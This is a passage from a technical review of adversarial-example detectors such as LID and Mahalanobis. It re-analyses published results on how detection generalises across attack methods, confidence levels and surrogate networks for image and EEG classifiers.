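| BIM, stopping at the boundary | 68.4 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 81.7 | 82.5 → 82.3 |
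| BIM, fixed number of steps | 98.7 → 89.7 | 97.3 → 2.7 | 99.8 → 91.6 |
| JSMA | 85.8 → 85.7 | 87.4 → 86.8 | 95.9 → 89.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91.4 → 91.2 | 91.4 → 91.3 | 98.9 → 93.3 |

When trained on FGSM and tested on the four other attacks, LID scored at most 8 points lower than when trained on the right attack, and 6 to 8 points lower on three of the four. Ma and colleagues concluded that different attacks move images into regions with similar dimensional properties. Comparing these scores only with LID's 82.4% on FGSM itself makes the transfer look better, because FGSM was the hardest of the five attacks for LID.

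The 2.7% AUC for dropout uncertainty is far worse than guessing, so the score separates the two groups well but the detector gives it the wrong sign. FGSM tends to raise uncertainty, so a detector trained on it gives the score a positive weight. But the long version of BIM usually lowers uncertainty, and a detector trained on that attack gives the score a negative weight and reaches 97.3%. With the weight reversed, the AUC should be 100 − 97.3 = 2.7%, which is what Ma and colleagues measured.

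Kernel density's 9-point loss on the same attack is harder to explain, because refitting a single score can only keep or reverse the ranking. Ma and colleagues rescaled the test attacks to fit the training data, which may have shifted them relative to the clean images.

Lee and colleagues repeated the test on two networks and three datasets and used FGSM to choose the detectors' other settings as well as the layer weights. The table uses the same format.

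| Target and dataset | Mahalanobis: BIM | Mahalanobis: DeepFool | Mahalanobis: Carlini–Wagner | LID: BIM | LID: DeepFool | LID: Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.8 → 99.5 | 83.4 → 83.4 | 87.3 → 88.0 | 99.7 → 94.6 | 85.1 → 70.9 | 80.1 → 71.5 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.2 → 98.3 | 77.6 → 75.6 | 87.1 → 86.2 | 98.2 → 68.6 | 70.2 → 69.7 | 73.4 → 72.4 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 99.3 → 99.1 | 95.1 → 93.5 | 97.0 → 97.0 | 94.9 → 92.2 | 91.8 → 80.1 | 94.7 → 85.1 |
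| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.6 → 98.9 | 91.6 → 78.1 | 95.8 → 93.9 | 96.3 → 95.4 | 88.5 → 71.9 | 82.2 → 77.5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 96.9 → 96.4 | 85.3 → 82.0 | 91.8 → 91.0 | 96.9 → 55.8 | 72.0 → 63.2 | 78.7 → 75.0 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 97.2 → 95.4 | 95.7 → 72.2 | 92.2 → 86.7 | 90.7 → 84.9 | 92.4 → 67.3 | 88.2 → 76.6 |

Mahalanobis generalised well here. It lost an average of 3.1 points over the 18 comparisons, while LID lost 11.2, and in 15 of them it lost no more than 3.3. The three larger losses were all on the ResNet, at 13.5 points for DeepFool on CIFAR-10, 23.5 for DeepFool on SVHN, and 5.4 for Carlini–Wagner on SVHN. On the DenseNet, the DeepFool losses for the same two datasets were zero and 1.6 points, so a favourable result on one target network may not carry over to another.

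The SVHN ResNet still labelled 13.2% of the DeepFool images correctly, compared with at most 0.5% for the other networks and datasets. A detector trained on DeepFool reached 95.7%, so these failed attacks can't explain the drop.

Lee and colleagues described LID, too, as generalising well, which is hard to reconcile with its fall from 96.9% to 55.8% for BIM on the CIFAR-100 ResNet. Their detector based on density and the highest softmax value did even worse, with its AUC for BIM dropping from 96.8% to 3.1% on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet. Ma and colleagues saw almost exactly the same reversal with dropout uncertainty.

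### When more layers make generalisation worse

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) provide the most detailed evidence in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*. They trained a separate 34-layer ResNet on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, discarded the images each network misclassified, and ran six attacks on the rest. They trained the detectors on the correctly classified images from a 1,000-image validation set and the attacked versions of those images.

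Cohen and colleagues built two versions of each detector, one using scores from all layers and one using only the last hidden layer's score. The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results. As before, the first AUC is for training on the row's attack and the second is for training on FGSM.

| Attack in the test | LID, all layers | LID, last hidden layer | Mahalanobis, all layers | Mahalanobis, last hidden layer |
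|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.18 | 90.12 | 99.80 | 96.80 |
| JSMA | 95.74 → 91.70 | 94.67 → 94.67 | 99.56 → 96.11 | 98.95 → 98.95 |
| DeepFool | 95.80 → 84.51 | 95.43 → 95.43 | 97.49 → 86.25 | 96.49 → 95.03 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.82 → 91.67 | 97.66 → 97.66 | 96.48 → 85.17 | 96.96 → 89.57 |
| PGD | 93.24 → 85.62 | 90.49 → 90.29 | 94.74 → 84.24 | 92.91 → 91.39 |
| EAD | 83.46 → 70.85 | 82.87 → 82.52 | 89.41 → 68.30 | 85.30 → 68.87 |

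When the detectors used all layers and were trained on FGSM, LID's AUC was 98.18% on FGSM and 70.85% on EAD, a gap of 27 points. About 15 of these points reflect the difficulty of EAD, since LID reached only 83.46% when trained on it. The other 13 come from training on FGSM instead of EAD. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 99.80% on FGSM and 68.30% on EAD. The difficulty of EAD accounts for 10 points of that gap and the choice of training attack for 21.

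With only the last hidden layer, LID has one score and no layer weights, and it lost almost no AUC when the attack changed. The small changes for PGD and EAD are consistent with a difference in the number of neighbours k, since Cohen and colleagues had selected 18 for FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, but 24 for PGD and 16 for EAD. Nearly all of the loss with all layers must therefore come from the weights. Adding the other layers raised LID's AUC on FGSM by 8 points but lowered the FGSM-trained detector's AUC on all five other attacks.

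The Mahalanobis detector lost 16 points on EAD even with a single layer. The likely cause is ε, the size of the change that the detector makes to the input before scoring it. The best ε was 0.0002 for FGSM but 0.00001 for EAD and Carlini–Wagner, the two attacks with the largest losses. For JSMA, which had the same best ε as FGSM, the AUC did not change. So a Mahalanobis detector can overfit to its training attack through both the layer weights and ε.

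Detection was much harder on CIFAR-100. With all layers and FGSM training, Mahalanobis fell to between 52% and 54% on DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, PGD and EAD. Training on the attack being tested would have given 74.4% for Carlini–Wagner and 78.5% for PGD, so the FGSM-trained detector missed a usable signal. LID lost little on DeepFool and EAD because it detected them poorly even when trained on them. It scored 51.2% and 51.0% with FGSM training, compared with 51.6% and 51.1% when trained on each attack.

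LID's weakness on this dataset may be partly due to the reference sample. Cohen and colleagues drew neighbours from minibatches of 100 images, which contain on average one image from each of the 100 classes. An ordinary image then has hardly any neighbours from its own class, so LID scores differ little between images inside a cluster and images between clusters.

Failed attacks may also complicate the results. EAD changed the label of only 48% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and Cohen and colleagues do not state directly whether they removed the failures. But on CIFAR-100, EAD succeeded 89% of the time and detection was worse, so failures cannot be the main explanation there.

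Their own detector had the same weakness. It checks whether the training images that most influenced the target model's decision are also the input's nearest neighbours. Switching to FGSM training reduced its AUC on EAD from 95.1% to 70.0% when it used all layers, but only from 88.1% to 87.0% when it used just the last hidden layer.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, tested Mahalanobis detectors on more recent attacks. They replaced logistic regression with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, because it performed best for every detector they tried. They also trained a general forest and a separate one for each predicted class, and flagged an input if either the general forest or the one for its predicted class detected an attack.

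The table gives the share of test images that the Mahalanobis detector classified correctly. Half the images were attacked, so guessing would give 50%. The first figure is for a detector trained on the same attack used in testing, and the second is for one trained on FGSM. APGD is one of the PGD versions in AutoAttack, and TinyImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Attack in the test | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt-50, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, TinyImageNet |
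|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 82.1 → 77.3 | 93.9 → 90.9 | 79.7 → 77.0 |
| BIM | 86.8 → 77.2 | 96.1 → 93.2 | 81.2 → 77.0 |
| AutoAttack | 80.5 → 72.1 | 83.9 → 73.1 | 78.4 → 60.4 |
| DeepFool | 91.5 → 80.1 | 97.3 → 82.7 | no same-attack test; 73.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 85.6 → 79.9 | 95.4 → 76.4 | no same-attack test; 75.5 |

These figures include attacks that failed to fool the target. Karkar and colleagues kept them because they considered this the harder test and wanted to catch failed attempts too. Their results for successful attacks alone are more worrying. On ResNeXt-50, a detector trained on Carlini–Wagner attacks caught 98.1% of the successful ones with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. The FGSM-trained detector caught 72.3% with a false-alarm rate of 7.7%. Because it both missed far more attacks and raised more false alarms, moving the threshold could not have restored the original performance.

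A detector that used only the statistical regularities of natural photographs, not the target's features, showed a sharper divide between attacks. After training on FGSM images from CIFAR-10, it classified 93.9% of images correctly for BIM and 92.1% for APGD, but only 51.4% for DeepFool and 50.8% for Carlini–Wagner. FGSM, BIM and APGD all move pixels according to the sign of the gradient, and they seem to leave similar traces in the image. Success on BIM after training on FGSM is therefore weak evidence that a detector can handle an unfamiliar attack.

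### Why the studies disagree

Lee and colleagues usually report more encouraging results than Cohen and colleagues. The two studies can be compared directly on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner because both used a 34-layer ResNet and trained their detectors on FGSM. Their AUCs are shown below.

| Dataset and attack | LID: Lee and colleagues | LID: Cohen and colleagues | Mahalanobis: Lee and colleagues | Mahalanobis: Cohen and colleagues |
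|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 71.9 | 84.5 | 78.1 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 77.5 | 91.7 | 93.9 | 85.2 |
| SVHN, DeepFool | 67.3 | 82.6 | 72.2 | 92.2 |
| SVHN, Carlini–Wagner | 76.6 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100, DeepFool | 63.2 | 51.2 | 82.0 | 52.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Carlini–Wagner | 75.0 | 59.1 | 91.0 | 53.7 |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Cohen and colleagues measured a higher AUC than Lee and colleagues in seven of eight cases. Their poor results come from CIFAR-100 and from EAD, an attack that Lee and colleagues did not test. The target models may also matter on CIFAR-100, where Lee and colleagues' ResNet labelled 78% of clean test images correctly and Cohen and colleagues' ResNet labelled 68%.

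The number of layers probably also contributes. Lee and colleagues took one score at the end of each block, whereas Cohen and colleagues used every activation layer and so had more weights to fit from a similar number of CIFAR images. But Ma and colleagues used 26 scores on their small network and lost at most 8 points. FGSM was hard to detect on that network, while the detectors in the other two studies reached 92% to 100% on FGSM. Those detectors may have learned to rely on an obvious sign that other attacks lack.

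Attack strength affects how obvious this sign is. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet that Lee and colleagues attacked, the largest pixel change averaged 0.25 for FGSM, 0.26 for BIM and 0.08 for Carlini–Wagner. A rule fitted to FGSM may be tuned to a larger disturbance than Carlini–Wagner produces. These studies mostly ran each attack at a single setting, so they don't measure the effect of attack confidence.

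Ma and colleagues and Lee and colleagues also included noisy images among the harmless training examples, but Cohen and colleagues did not. However, accuracy did not improve when Karkar and colleagues added noisy images. No study has varied the dataset, the layers, the attack strength and the noise one at a time, so their separate contributions remain unknown.

### Results since 2024

Better training attacks would not solve the whole problem, because the scores respond differently to different attacks. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 detectors normally used to spot unfamiliar images, including the Mahalanobis detector. These detectors work with an already trained classifier and rely on ordinary data, so they have no training attack to overfit. The attacks included masked PGD, which alters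 only a small patch of the image but does not limit how much the pixels in that patch can change.

| Target and dataset | PGD | Masked PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.48 | 69.86 | 79.22 | 79.60 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 84.18 | 50.63 | 51.31 | 52.53 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 99.95 | 89.98 | 52.93 | 49.18 |

On ImageNet, the same detector on the same network separated PGD images from normal ones almost perfectly but performed at chance level on DeepFool images. DeepFool fooled the network every time and FGSM did so 93% of the time, so failed attacks don't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that PGD keeps changing an image until its steps run out, while DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary and leaves the features closer to normal.

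Scores based on the network's output could rank attacked inputs as less suspicious than clean ones, as dropout uncertainty did in 2018. One of the 16 detectors treats an input as suspicious when its largest logit is low. On ImageNet, its AUC was 74.16% for FGSM and 0.12% for PGD, because PGD images had higher logits than clean images. Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate and found partial success only for the Mahalanobis detector and a variant of it.

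Newer work still uses FGSM-trained versions of the old detectors as baselines. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) trained LID, Mahalanobis and a third detector, EPS-AD, on FGSM alone. These detectors had slightly higher overall accuracy than the paper's new method, which needs no training on attacks, but the new method did better on Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. Earlier studies found the same weakness in FGSM-trained detectors. Zhang, Hu and colleagues' 2026 framework also uses LID and Mahalanobis as baselines on CIFAR, with the same four attacks that Lee and colleagues chose in 2018.

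Some recent papers report detectors that generalise much better, though the results again depend on the choice of attacks. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on FGSM and reports an average accuracy of 99.8% on other gradient-based attacks, most of them close relatives of FGSM such as BIM and PGD. On TIPIM, which the paper classes as a physical attack, accuracy was 94.5% and macro-F1, which weights the clean and attacked classes equally, was 84.4%. *FeatureLens* (2025) used a more varied set of attacks, training separately on FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DAmageNet (a ready-made collection of adversarial images) and testing each time on the others and on a mixture. It reports substantial gains from using image features that do not depend on the target model, but it compares its detectors with two other recent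 methods and not with LID or Mahalanobis.

### The comparison a transfer test needs

Cohen and colleagues trained a Mahalanobis detector on FGSM attacks against a CIFAR-10 ResNet and, without using a surrogate model, measured an AUC of 68.3% on EAD attacks, compared with 99.8% on FGSM. If a researcher repeated the test with EAD attacks from a surrogate and measured 68%, the change of network might have had no effect, because changing only the attack method lowers the AUC by about as much.

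The right baseline is the AUC of the same FGSM-trained detector on EAD attacks made directly on the target. Both tests should use the same attack settings and count only successful attacks. Only a further drop below this baseline could be due to the surrogate.

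## How many of the attacks that fool the target does the LID detector miss?

In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) trained an LID detector on one attack against the target model. They then ran the same attack, at the same confidence setting κ, on a different network and passed the resulting images to the target. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, the detector caught 89.17% of Carlini–Wagner attacks generated on the target itself, but only 1.01% of those transferred from the other network. However, the target still labelled 96.30% of the transferred images correctly, so most of the attacks that the detector missed did not fool the target.

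### The experiment

Lu and colleagues selected 1,000 correctly classified test images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10. The targets were the networks from the paper by Ma and colleagues that introduced the LID detector, a 5-layer network with 99.29% accuracy on MNIST and a 12-layer network with 84.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The surrogates were the networks from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper, which have accuracies of 99.5% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10.

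Lu and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack and the elastic-net attack (EAD) at κ = 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and counted any wrong label as a success. EAD usually finds several images that fool the attacked network, so it needs a rule for choosing one. Chen and colleagues describe two rules. The elastic-net rule picks the image with the smallest combined penalty, β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖², and the L1 rule picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute pixel changes. Lu and colleagues tested both, with β set to 0.1.

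The detector used LID scores from all layers, with Ma and colleagues' default settings. The main tests used a separate detector for each combination of attack, rule and κ. This favours the defender, who in practice would not know which κ an attacker chose.

### Same-model results and attack confidence

Each cell below gives the AUC and then the detection rate, both in per cent, for attacks made directly on the target.

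| κ | MNIST: Carlini–Wagner | MNIST: EAD, elastic-net rule | MNIST: EAD, L1 rule | CIFAR-10: Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10: EAD, elastic-net rule | CIFAR-10: EAD, L1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2 / 58.6 | 87.9 / 60.4 | 88.0 / 58.2 | 99.1 / 89.2 | 82.2 / 42.9 | 93.9 / 64.7 |
| 10 | 86.0 / 53.8 | 84.5 / 53.5 | 85.2 / 51.9 | 93.9 / 65.4 | 92.3 / 60.4 | 87.2 / 49.8 |
| 20 | 78.6 / 36.8 | 79.0 / 36.5 | 78.8 / 38.4 | 83.2 / 43.2 | 87.1 / 46.9 | 84.6 / 43.6 |
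| 30 | 77.8 / 31.5 | 78.2 / 35.3 | 78.5 / 36.0 | 82.9 / 43.3 | 82.9 / 44.3 | 81.4 / 41.5 |
| 40 | 81.9 / 48.9 | 82.0 / 45.6 | 83.0 / 49.5 | 82.9 / 40.4 | 82.9 / 41.3 | 83.0 / 41.7 |

At κ = 0, the detector's AUC against the Carlini–Wagner attack matches the 98.9% that Ma and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10, but is 10 points below their 99.2% on MNIST. As κ rises to 20, detection of the attack falls sharply on both datasets, even though the detector was trained on attacks with the same κ.

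A likely reason is that a larger κ pushes the image out of the high-LID region between classes and further into the wrong class, where its neighbours look more like those of a clean image.

On MNIST, detection recovers at κ = 40. The same group found a similar dip with MagNet in *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (Hsu, Lu and colleagues, 2018). MagNet reconstructs each image with a network trained on clean data, flags images that are reconstructed poorly and tries to repair the rest. On CIFAR-10, it flagged or correctly relabelled 80.1% of same-model Carlini–Wagner attacks at κ = 0, 48.0% at κ = 20 and 97.3% at κ = 80. *TREND* found that raising κ also enlarges the change to the image, and at some point the larger change may itself reveal the attack.

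Lu and colleagues concluded that LID is ineffective against EAD even at low confidence. Their CIFAR-10 results at κ = 0 support this, but on MNIST the detector caught all three versions of the attack about equally often. The CIFAR-10 figures for EAD are erratic. At κ = 0, the detection rate is 42.9% with the elastic-net rule and 64.7% with the L1 rule, but at κ = 10 the rate is higher with the elastic-net rule. Differences of 10 or 20 points between neighbouring cells may therefore partly reflect chance in how each detector was fitted.

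A detector trained only on κ = 0 attacks does much worse on high-confidence attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used Ma and colleagues' detector, which was trained on Carlini–Wagner attacks, and trained another on FGSM. They then made high-confidence attacks without accounting for the detector, changing no pixel by more than 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacks cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. LID accepted 97% of them as clean, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

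Ma and colleagues tried to evade their own detector by adding an LID penalty to the attack, but this failed at least 95.7% of the time. Athalye and colleagues explained that the penalty only tracks the distances to an image's current neighbours, which change as the attack alters the image. Raising κ worked without the penalty, which led Athalye and colleagues to ask whether high LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks.

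### Training on mixed confidences

A defender who doesn't know the attack's confidence level, κ, could train the detector on several values at once. Lu and colleagues combined attacks from all five confidence levels, which gave the detector five times as many adversarial examples. It caught less than 45% of attacks in every test, and its AUC stayed below 85%.

On CIFAR-10, detection of Carlini–Wagner attacks fell most at low confidence, from 89.2% to 44.6% at κ = 0 and from 65.4% to 43.1% at κ = 10. For κ from 20 to 40, it changed by about a percentage point or less. On MNIST, detection also fell at κ = 40, from 48.9% to 39.2%.

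Lu and colleagues called the result surprising, but the detector's design may explain it. The detector uses logistic regression, which gives each layer a single weight. If low-confidence attacks raise the LID in a late layer and high-confidence attacks do not, no weight for that layer suits both. Training on more examples can't fix this, but a more flexible classifier might.

### Transferred attacks

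For each dataset, the next table gives the percentage of transferred images that the detector flagged, the percentage that the target labelled correctly, and the percentage that the target labelled correctly and the detector did not flag. EAD used the elastic-net rule.

| Attack | κ | MNIST: flagged | MNIST: correct | MNIST: correct, not flagged | CIFAR-10: flagged | CIFAR-10: correct | CIFAR-10: correct, not flagged |
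|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 25.90 | 98.89 | 73.48 | 1.01 | 96.30 | 95.28 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 10 | 39.41 | 90.42 | 54.93 | 9.68 | 94.52 | 87.26 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 20 | 34.67 | 57.96 | 36.79 | 16.05 | 90.95 | 79.49 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 30 | 38.10 | 23.38 | 11.08 | 17.45 | 88.15 | 75.92 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 40 | 36.29 | 5.24 | 2.31 | 17.70 | 84.45 | 72.73 |
| EAD | 0 | 38.20 | 94.65 | 59.37 | 14.52 | 93.63 | 81.14 |
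| EAD | 10 | 47.47 | 64.51 | 33.56 | 15.41 | 88.28 | 78.21 |
| EAD | 20 | 36.29 | 28.72 | 15.32 | 21.78 | 81.78 | 68.66 |
| EAD | 30 | 29.43 | 8.16 | 4.73 | 21.14 | 77.45 | 65.09 |
| EAD | 40 | 31.25 | 1.81 | 0.80 | 23.43 | 69.29 | 57.19 |

The success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack rises from 1% at κ = 0 to 95% at κ = 40 on MNIST, but only from 4% to 16% on CIFAR-10. Even on MNIST, 42% of the attacks transferred at κ = 20, whereas nearly all did in Carlini and Wagner's own test. *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, however, found that raising κ on the surrogate did not reliably make Carlini–Wagner attacks fool Amazon's and Baidu's image-recognition services more often.

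Lu and colleagues concluded from their table that transfer lowers the detection rate further. But nearly all same-model Carlini–Wagner attacks fool the target, at least on CIFAR-10, where Ma and colleagues measured 0.01% accuracy after the attack. Comparing the flagged column with the same-model results therefore means comparing transferred attacks, most of which failed, with attacks that mostly succeeded.

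### Detection among successful attacks

Lu and colleagues did not report what share of the successful transferred attacks the detector caught. The rates in this section are calculated from the three percentages they did report in their table.

For EAD at κ = 40 on CIFAR-10, the calculation is:

1. The target labels 69.29% of the images correctly, so 100 − 69.29 = 30.71% are successful attacks.
2. Of all images, 57.19% are correct and not flagged, so 69.29 − 57.19 = 12.10% are failed attacks that the detector flagged.
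3. The detector flags 23.43% of all images, so 23.43 − 12.10 = 11.33% are successful attacks that it flagged.
4. The detection rate among successful attacks is 11.33 / 30.71 = 36.9%.

The calculation treats the last percentage, which Lu and colleagues call the classification rate "post detection", as a share of all images. Reading it as a share of only the images that the detector accepted leads to a contradiction. For the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 0 on MNIST, the detector accepted 74.10% of the images. If the target labelled 73.48% of those correctly, the images both accepted and correctly labelled would make up 54.4% of all images. The target labelled 98.89% of all images correctly, so flagged images that it labelled correctly would have to make up the other 44.4%, but the detector flagged only 25.90%.

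The test appears to have used 992 MNIST images and 785 CIFAR-10 images instead of 1,000, since with those totals every percentage corresponds to a whole number of images. Lu and colleagues used the code that Ma (2018) published as *lid adversarial subspace detection*, which discards images that the target mislabels before the attack. This may account for the missing images.

The next table compares the same-model detection rate with the detection rate among successful transferred attacks, both in per cent. The number of attacks caught and the number that succeeded are in brackets.

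| Attack | κ | MNIST: same-model | MNIST: successful transfers | CIFAR-10: same-model | CIFAR-10: successful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 58.6 | 45.5 (5 of 11) | 89.2 | 0.0 (0 of 29) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 10 | 53.8 | 41.1 (39 of 95) | 65.4 | 44.2 (19 of 43) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 20 | 36.8 | 32.1 (134 of 417) | 43.2 | 50.7 (36 of 71) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 30 | 31.5 | 33.7 (256 of 760) | 43.3 | 44.1 (41 of 93) |
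| Carlini–Wagner | 40 | 48.9 | 35.2 (331 of 940) | 40.4 | 38.5 (47 of 122) |
| EAD | 0 | 60.4 | 54.7 (29 of 53) | 42.9 | 32.0 (16 of 50) |
| EAD | 10 | 53.5 | 46.6 (164 of 352) | 60.4 | 45.7 (42 of 92) |
| EAD | 20 | 36.5 | 32.1 (227 of 707) | 46.9 | 47.6 (68 of 143) |
| EAD | 30 | 35.3 | 28.3 (258 of 911) | 44.3 | 39.0 (69 of 177) |
| EAD | 40 | 45.6 | 30.8 (300 of 974) | 41.3 | 36.9 (89 of 241) |

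For Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 with κ between 20 and 40, most of the apparent effect of transfer disappears when only successful attacks are counted. Over all images, the detection rate is 23 to 27 points lower for transferred attacks than for same-model attacks. Among successful attacks, it is 8 points higher at κ = 20, 1 point higher at κ = 30 and 2 points lower at κ = 40. The gain at κ = 20 comes from only 71 attacks and has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so it isn't evidence that transferred attacks are easier to detect.

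At κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, the LID detector does catch a smaller share of transferred attacks than of same-model attacks. It caught none of the 29 successful Carlini–Wagner attacks, so its true detection rate is unlikely to exceed 10%, compared with 89.2% for same-model attacks. For EAD with the L1 rule, it caught 12 of 50 (24.0%), compared with 64.7%. These drops are large, but the attacks rarely work at this setting. The 29 Carlini–Wagner images may also be unusual, since a small change designed for another network was enough to fool the target.

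On MNIST, the drop in detection is clearest at κ = 40, where nearly every attack succeeds, so removing the failures barely changes the results. Detection falls by about 14 points for the Carlini–Wagner attack, 15 for EAD with the elastic-net rule and 19 for EAD with the L1 rule. Each group has about 1,000 attacks, so these drops are too large to be due to chance.

However, the strength of the attacks may have changed along with the source network. An attack that reaches a margin of 40 on the surrogate may produce a much smaller margin for the wrong label on the target. A detector trained on same-model attacks at κ = 40 would then be tested on weaker attacks than those it was trained on, even though κ was the same.

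On CIFAR-10 with κ of 20 or more, the detector flags successful attacks two to four times as often as failed ones. On MNIST at κ = 40, it flags 56% of failed Carlini–Wagner attacks but only 35% of successful ones, so there it seems to respond more to the altered pixels than to the wrong label. Attacks do change MNIST images much more than CIFAR-10 images. In Ma and colleagues' tests at κ = 0, the average straight-line (L2) change was 4.21 on MNIST and 0.37 on CIFAR-10.

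An attack succeeds only if it both fools the target and gets past the detector. For transferred EAD at κ = 40, 19% of all attempts do both on CIFAR-10 and 68% on MNIST. If every same-model attack fooled the target, the shares for those attacks would be 59% and 54%. On that assumption, attacking the target directly works much better on CIFAR-10, but using the surrogate works better on MNIST.

### The missing false-alarm rate

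Lu and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate or a threshold for any of these detection rates. Ma's code flags an input when the logistic regression estimates a probability of attack above 50%. The training data contain one clean and one noisy image for every attack, so only a third of the examples are adversarial. If Lu and colleagues kept this threshold, a detector with weak evidence would tend to label inputs harmless, which may explain some of the low detection rates. Athalye and colleagues measured the only comparable false-alarm rate, 2%, but they used different detectors.

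This gap matters less when comparing same-model and transferred attacks at the same κ. If both tests use the same detector and threshold, the false-alarm rate is also the same, so a lower detection rate means that more attacks get through with no reduction in false alarms. Comparisons between different values of κ are less reliable because each value has its own detector, though the same-model AUC also falls as κ rises.

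Lu and colleagues give no AUC for transferred attacks, so a lower threshold might recover some of the loss on MNIST. In their later work on MagNet, Hsu and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their new detector's threshold to give a 0.5% false-alarm rate on clean images.

### How failed attacks change the AUC

Counting failed attacks distorts the AUC in the same way as the detection rate. If a share s of the attacks succeed, the overall AUC is a weighted average:

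AUC(all) = s · AUC(successful) + (1 − s) · AUC(failed).

Suppose a detector has an AUC of 95% on successful attacks and 50% on failed ones, which it cannot distinguish from clean images. If 40% of the attacks succeed, its overall AUC is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 50 = 68%. The detector still separates successful attacks from clean images very well, but a reader who saw only the 68% might conclude that it no longer works on transferred attacks.

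The overall AUC alone can't show how many successful attacks the detector misses. If 40% of attacks succeed, an overall AUC of 68% is consistent with any AUC from 20% to 100% on the successful ones, depending on how the detector scores the failed ones. A study has to report results for successful and failed attacks separately, or at least give enough figures to separate them, as Lu and colleagues did for the detection rate.

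Counting failed attacks can also make one surrogate's attacks look harder to detect than another's. Suppose a detector catches 50% of successful attacks and 10% of failed ones from either of two surrogates. If 80% of the attacks from one surrogate succeed and 10% from the other, the overall detection rates are 42% and 14%, although the detector catches successful attacks from both equally often.

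## How far does detection fall when the attack comes from a different architecture?

Lu and colleagues used only one surrogate per dataset, so they couldn't test whether its architecture mattered. Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, transferred attacks between three architectures and kept the attack method fixed. Averaged over their tests, LID's AUC was 88% on same-model attacks, 75% on attacks from a separately trained network with the target's architecture, and 66% on attacks from a different architecture. The averages for Mahalanobis were 76%, 57% and 54%. The transfer tests also counted attacks that failed to fool the target, which may explain most of LID's fall but not Mahalanobis's.

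### The same attack from another network

Chen and Wu worked with electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. A brain–computer interface classifies these recordings to control a device, such as a wheelchair. One of their datasets has 340 recordings from each of 16 people, and the classifier has to tell whether the person had just received good or bad feedback. The other has 576 recordings from each of nine people, who were imagining moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue.

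All three classifiers are convolutional networks. EEGNet is a compact design for EEG data, DeepCNN has four convolutional blocks, and ShallowCNN has one. None is very accurate. Averaged over the classes, their accuracy was 63% to 65% on the feedback recordings, where guessing would give 50%, and 44% to 45% on the motor imagery recordings, where guessing would give 25%.

In each round, Chen and Wu tested on one person, trained two surrogates on one other person each, and trained the target on everyone else. The surrogates learned to imitate the target's outputs. So even a surrogate with the target's architecture had different weights and had learned from far fewer recordings. All the transferred attacks used FGSM with a budget of 0.1.

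Each detector used only the target's last layer, so it had a single score. This was LID, Mahalanobis distance or dropout uncertainty, which Feinman and colleagues had paired with kernel density. In the tests below, the detectors were trained on FGSM attacks on the target, so the source network is the only deliberate change. Each cell gives the AUC in per cent for LID, then Mahalanobis.

| Task and target | Same-model attack | From an EEGNet | From a DeepCNN | From a ShallowCNN |
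|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery, EEGNet | 92.02 / 92.00 | 86.92 / 77.29 | 68.78 / 53.51 | 70.67 / 53.61 |
| Motor imagery, DeepCNN | 77.30 / 63.73 | 59.45 / 56.52 | 65.57 / 55.23 | 69.45 / 56.70 |
| Motor imagery, ShallowCNN | 81.90 / 70.89 | 62.40 / 54.62 | 67.26 / 56.21 | 73.57 / 54.53 |
| Feedback, EEGNet | 96.49 / 93.62 | 75.48 / 52.19 | 75.52 / 51.61 | 61.91 / 52.42 |
| Feedback, DeepCNN | 89.49 / 71.08 | 76.07 / 50.77 | 78.64 / 50.55 | 57.13 / 52.24 |
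| Feedback, ShallowCNN | 92.62 / 67.05 | 62.79 / 55.51 | 62.77 / 54.40 | 70.95 / 52.82 |

In the first row, both detectors lose some AUC when the attack comes from another EEGNet and much more when it comes from a different architecture. This is consistent with detection getting worse as the surrogate becomes less like the target.

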